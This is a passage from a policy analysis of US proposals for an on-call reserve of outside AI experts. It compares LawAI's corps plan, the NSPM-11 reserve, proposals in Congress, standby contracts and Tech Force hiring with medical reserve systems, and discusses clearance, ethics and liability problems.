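LawAI also wants employers to make up the difference between a reservist's federal pay and her usual salary, and to let her keep earning stock. Chen's special status would allow this, though most federal employees can't accept outside pay for their government work. The pay and stock would make Chen easier to recruit. But an AI company would then be paying her while she advised the government about AI, so the conflict of interest would be worse than if she had taken unpaid leave.

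Reservists would also get job protection like that of military reservists, whose employers generally have to take them back after their service. Hardly any Medical Reserve Corps volunteers have such a right, so this would be a large improvement on the health model. It wouldn't make Chen's employer more willing to lose her during an emergency, but LawAI suggests inducements for employers, such as public recognition, tax incentives and the chance for staff to gain clearances and crisis experience.

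Former officials told LawAI that civilian reserves are especially vulnerable to coordination failure. Their members come from different institutions, have rarely worked together and may not know who is in charge. The proposal therefore includes regular exercises, perhaps twice a year, in which reservists and agencies would work through a simulated crisis and review what went wrong. The office could hold the exercises alongside major AI conferences, which many reservists would attend anyway.

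LawAI compares four possible homes for the corps:

- **The White House** has prestige and has hosted technical teams before, such as the U.S. Digital Service. It has little capacity to run operations, and a new administration could lose interest.
- **The Department of Energy** employs many scientists and has long experience of working with universities and companies, but emergency response isn't its main job.
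- **The Department of Homeland Security** has legal authority over emergency preparedness and has run a surge force of its own. But a number of researchers at leading AI companies said they would be less likely to join a program it sponsored, because of its bureaucracy and the work it does.
- **The National Institute of Standards and Technology** hosts the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small team that understands AI failures well. The center is already busy and has little experience of crises.

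The recruitment problem at Homeland Security looks like the most serious of these drawbacks. An agency can learn to run exercises or hire emergency planners, but a reserve is of little use if the best people refuse to join it.

LawAI prefers that Congress create the corps, because only Congress can relax the pay rules and give the program its own budget. The executive branch could act faster without Congress. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, could set up a Schedule A hiring authority for reservists, and another agency could run the program.

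### One sentence in a presidential memorandum

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) without waiting for Congress. The memorandum covers the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. Section 5(b) gave OPM's director 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. Its members would come from outside government and help with AI national security issues "as needed".

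The provision is one sentence long, and much of it lists the officials OPM must involve, including the Department of Homeland Security, with which it must coordinate, and the defense, energy and intelligence leadership, whom it must consult. The provision doesn't specify the reserve's size, its members' legal status or pay, or who would vet them and call them up. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds only that the members will be "top non-governmental experts". Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum within 90 days. It may contain more, but an expert without a clearance couldn't read it before deciding whether to join.

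The reserve's purpose is unclear too. The provision is in a section on "Building Capacity for AI Adoption", which suggests that reservists would help the government use AI. A reserve like that might not have people who could trace what 700 runaway agents had done. The memorandum defines "AI incident response", which covers recovery from malfunctions and attacks, but the sentence on the reserve doesn't use the term.

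OPM only had to "initiate efforts" by the deadline. The memorandum is also subject to the availability of appropriations, so a full reserve depends on money that Congress may not provide.

### After the deadline

The 120 days ended on October 3. The next day, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal officials who coordinate his administration's AI strategy. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, is its vice chair. In an October 12 interview, Kupor said the group was working on how the government could verify AI companies' safety claims for itself, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. A reserve could supply some of the people to do this verification.

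More details of the reserve came out by accident. On December 1, OPM briefly published a draft recruitment website and then took it down. A spokesperson told the Washington Sun, which had obtained screenshots, that staff had published it in error. Wolfram's *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026) summarizes the Sun's report and carries a notice that its author may have used AI to prepare it, so the details are best treated as provisional:

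- Members would keep their regular jobs in the private sector and advise the Defense Department in emergencies.
- They would explain to federal leaders where advanced models are reliable, where they fail, and what that means for critical systems.
- They would have to be U.S. citizens with security clearances.
- They would probably serve as special government employees, and they would not advise on matters tied to their own employers.

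OPM had started work on a reserve, as the memorandum required. But two months after the deadline, it was still working out the conflict-of-interest rules with federal ethics officials and was apparently not ready to recruit anyone.

The clearance requirement affects both how quickly OPM can fill the reserve and who can join it. If OPM wants only people who already have clearances, it could fill the reserve fairly quickly, mostly from defense contractors and former officials, but it would miss many of the people who know most about the newest models. If OPM intends to sponsor new clearances, the reserve could include those people but would take many months to build.

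The rule about employers could also exclude most of the reserve during an industry-wide crisis, which would involve nearly every member's employer. But a rule that covered only Chen's own employer would let her advise on whether to shut down a competitor's system. OPM would do better to consider what each member stands to gain from a particular assignment.

### The case for a reserve in law

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thinks a presidential memorandum is too weak a basis for the reserve. In the group's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik argues that the reserve has no dedicated funding and no statute to help it survive a change of administration. The group wants Congress to create a "Cleared AI Talent Reserve" through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense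 policy. The government would clear experts from industry and universities in advance and activate them at short notice.

The House drafts of the 2027 act that Viteznik reviewed in June had several provisions on technical staff, but she did not find a reserve among them:

- Section 833 would require the military's civilian purchasing staff to maintain their digital and AI literacy.
- Section 834 would make people in critical purchasing jobs demonstrate such skills. The department could not accept a completed course or a certificate as sufficient proof.
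- Section 1106 would test a way of bringing engineers from Tech Force, a federal hiring program, into the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). It favors skills tests over screening by credentials.
- Section 1108 would test faster recruitment in critical technologies, including AI.

These were early drafts, and Congress could still add a reserve or drop any of the four sections. As drafted, the sections would help the department hire and assess its own staff. Section 834 is the most useful for a reserve because it reflects the same doubt about paper qualifications that makes a supervised test attractive for AI reservists.

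The health systems partly support the case for a statute. Congress has kept paying for the Medical Reserve Corps even when the president's budget proposed ending its funding. But the amount is small, and the ESAR-VHP registries show that a statute doesn't guarantee a uniform system.

Passing a statute also takes time, and lawmakers can draft it badly. In discussing an expansion of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, LawAI warns that an authority that applies only during an emergency would prevent agencies from recruiting people beforehand. That would defeat the purpose of a reserve. Congress could avoid this by letting the program recruit at any time and requiring a formal decision only to activate reservists.

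### Standby contracts

The government could also pay companies to keep experts available, and LawAI describes several ways to do this. An agency could add a clause to ordinary contracts that lets it move the contractor's AI staff to crisis work. It could put experts on "zero-hour" retainers and pay only for the hours they serve. Or it could sign framework contracts with several companies, which would compete for specific tasks when a crisis came. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already signs contracts for goods and services before disasters.

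Under a contract, an employer earns money by releasing people, which gives it a reason to do so. This could matter a great deal, because contractors supplied most of California's extra medical staff in the pandemic's first winter, while the Health Corps supplied hardly any.

The comparison is imperfect because California could draw on a large market for temporary nurses. In some AI specialties, only a few companies have suitable experts, and in an industry-wide crisis those companies may earn more by using their experts themselves. A contract with a fixed penalty for failing to send anyone would help, but companies would charge more to accept it.

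Contracts have other drawbacks. Framework contracts generally take months to set up, and the contractors' staff still need clearances. Joint exercises are harder to arrange with contractors than in a reserve corps. Contractors also may not direct federal employees or make decisions reserved for the government, so an agency needs its own people who understand the work well enough to supervise it.

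### Permanent staff

Those supervisors would have to come from the permanent workforce. LawAI agrees that the government needs more permanent staff, but argues that permanent hiring can't meet the whole need. Federal pay is too low to attract hundreds of leading specialists, and people who leave the industry may fall behind as models change.

Suppose the government hired 200 permanent specialists at $500,000 a year each, for a total of $100 million a year. If they were instead reservists who attended two three-day exercises at $750 a day, their pay would be 200 × 6 × $750 = $900,000. These figures are invented, and they leave out the program office, the clearances and the cost of a real crisis. The permanent staff would also be at work every day and might prevent some crises.

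Besides a reserve, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes higher pay for AI jobs in national security and scholarships for graduate students who agree to work for the government afterwards.

Permanent capacity can disappear quickly. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal government's main cybersecurity agency, lost roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its staff, in the first months of Trump's second term. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary said the agency probably needed about 600 more employees and hiring them could take a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The agency has since waived its normal hiring limits and added more than 200 people.

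### Tech Force: hired but not yet at work

OPM has recent experience recruiting technologists through Tech Force, a program it launched in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into federal agencies. They take two-year jobs, so they aren't reservists, but OPM would face some of the same hiring problems with an AI reserve.

FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) gives these figures, measured against a goal of 1,000 for the first group:

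| 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| April | OPM began offering candidates to agencies |
| May | About 200 hired, of whom 10 had been onboarded |
| June | About 60 onboarded |
| November | About 500 onboarded and working |

In May, only about 5 percent of the people agencies had hired were ready to work. New staff first have to be onboarded, which means getting the building passes, computers, accounts and training they need. According to LawAI, the wait for computers and system access alone is normally a few weeks. Dawn Zimmer, the Department of Energy's chief information officer, said in June that onboarding took a long time even when Tech Force supplied the candidates. Another official, Pete Waterman, blamed the preference federal hiring rules give to veterans.

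LawAI's *US Tech Force* anticipated some of these problems. OPM recruits the engineers, but each agency has to hire, onboard and pay for them, and security clearances can add months. LawAI suggested that OPM match candidates to agencies instead of letting agencies compete for them, and that agencies use interim clearances.

Tech Force did better than the May figure suggests. Between June and November, agencies onboarded nearly 90 people a month, and an OPM spokesperson insisted that the program would reach its goal. A wait of several months is also tolerable when someone is coming for two years, but if Chen is needed for only three weeks, she would arrive too late to help.

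A reserve could complete the paperwork and issue the computer before a crisis, but it would then have to keep each member's access and training current. A Tech Force engineer uses her account every day, but Chen might not log in for a year, and by then her password, building pass and annual security training could all have expired. A reserve should count only members who could start work the next day, and it could use its exercises to identify them.

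OPM might also create a part-time reserve by keeping Tech Force engineers on call after they leave. The first will finish their two years around May 2028. They would already know how an agency works and whom to ask for help, much like the Medical Reserve Corps volunteers who trained in their local emergency room. But most would be software engineers a few years into their careers, and few would have investigated a misbehaving AI model, so they would be more useful helping outside experts get started. OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* describes a branch of Tech Force that recruits engineers for the Department of War. Engineers who complete that branch would suit a reserve that advises the department.

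### The plans and the health systems side by side

The table leaves out permanent staff and Tech Force because they are already at work and don't need to be activated. "Not stated" means that the answer isn't in the published plan.

| System or plan | Who verifies | Who recognizes the result | Who activates | Who pays | Who is liable | How often members practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Reserve Corps | The local unit | Each host decides | Usually local officials | Mostly local and state health departments, with some federal money | Depends on state law | Varies from monthly drills to none |
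| ESAR-VHP | The state, using licensing boards and employers | Other states, where the uniform act applies; each hospital still decides | The state, after a request | The state runs the registry | Depends on state law | No national schedule |
| EMAC | The state that issued the license | The receiving state | The two states, after a governor's declaration | The requesting state | The requesting state, for the sending state's officers and employees | No fixed schedule |
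| National AI Reserve Corps | The program office, with federal clearances; no skills test | Federal agencies; AI companies not stated | The program office, after an agency's request | The federal government, with possible top-ups from employers | Not stated | Perhaps twice a year |
| NSPM-11 reserve | Not stated, though the draft website required a clearance | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
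| Cleared AI Talent Reserve | The government, for clearances; skills not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Congress would fund it | Not stated | Not stated |
| Standby contracts | The contractor picks staff; the government clears them | The agency that signed the contract | The agency, under the contract | The agency | Depends on the contract | Not stated |

The NSPM-11 row is nearly empty because the memorandum has only one sentence on the reserve, and the draft website adds little. OPM may have answers that it hasn't published. The National AI Reserve Corps row is much more complete, and it is more specific about practice than the row for any of the health systems.

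None of the three reserve plans addresses liability. For the National AI Reserve Corps, Chen's status as a temporary federal employee would probably resolve part of this. She should generally have the same protection from lawsuits over honest mistakes as permanent staff, as members of the National Disaster Medical System do. It is less clear who would compensate an AI company if she exposed its secrets while working for the government, or a hospital if it followed her advice and shut down the wrong system. Uncertainty about liability kept some volunteers and organizations out of the health systems, so a reserve should settle these questions before it recruits.

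The other important gap is recognition by AI companies. All the reserve plans would bring experts into the government. A clearance would let Chen read classified intelligence about a stolen model, but it wouldn't oblige the company that built the model to show her its logs. METR's investigators got access to OpenAI through an agreement with the company, and none of the published plans would give a reservist the same access.

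Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 might also help. In it, Trump told defense, energy and intelligence officials to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect American AI technology. These partnerships may include joint exercises, sharing information about threats and help with vetting personnel. A partnership agreement could also list the reservists a company would admit in a crisis and what each could see. It would then settle the terms for one company in advance, roughly as EMAC does for a state.

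### Doubts about a reserve

Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists told the Washington Sun that a "band aid" of temporary advisers would not be enough. According to Wolfram, the administration has pushed thousands of technology workers out of federal jobs. An agency without skilled staff may not notice a problem in time to call Chen, or may not understand her answer.

The health systems lend this objection some support, since New York's hospitals filled many of their gaps in 2020 with their own retrained staff. Supporters of a reserve largely accept it, though. LawAI first recommends that agencies find out which AI experts they already employ, and its last recommendation is that they improve their ability to hire. The main danger is political, because an administration could cite a list of volunteers as a reason not to rebuild its staff.

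A second worry is ethics. Dan Meyer, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, said of putting unpaid outsiders under the government's strict rules, "It has been tried, and it has been difficult." Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency used the same special status for its staff and attracted heavy scrutiny. Writing about borrowed company employees in general, LawAI argues that crisis work is short and mostly technical, which gives people less room to influence policy for their employers' benefit.

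That is persuasive when Chen is reading logs but less so when she is asked whether a competitor's system should stay switched on. The reserve could limit her to reporting what she found and how sure she is, and leave the decision to a permanent official. The agency would again need someone who understood her report.

Companies have different doubts. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, the law firm Crowell & Moring points out that the memorandum doesn't explain how the reserve will be created, and asks on what terms the government would get access to private-sector staff and proprietary knowledge. An engineer who advises the Defense Department on why models fail will find it hard not to draw on what she learned at work, and her employer may regard some of that as a trade secret.

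A written agreement between the reserve, the expert and her employer could settle what she may disclose. It should also make clear that the employer can refuse to lend her. In the same memorandum, Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policies. The memorandum does not make refusing to lend staff a reason for ending a contract, but a company that earns a lot from the government may not want to risk refusing.
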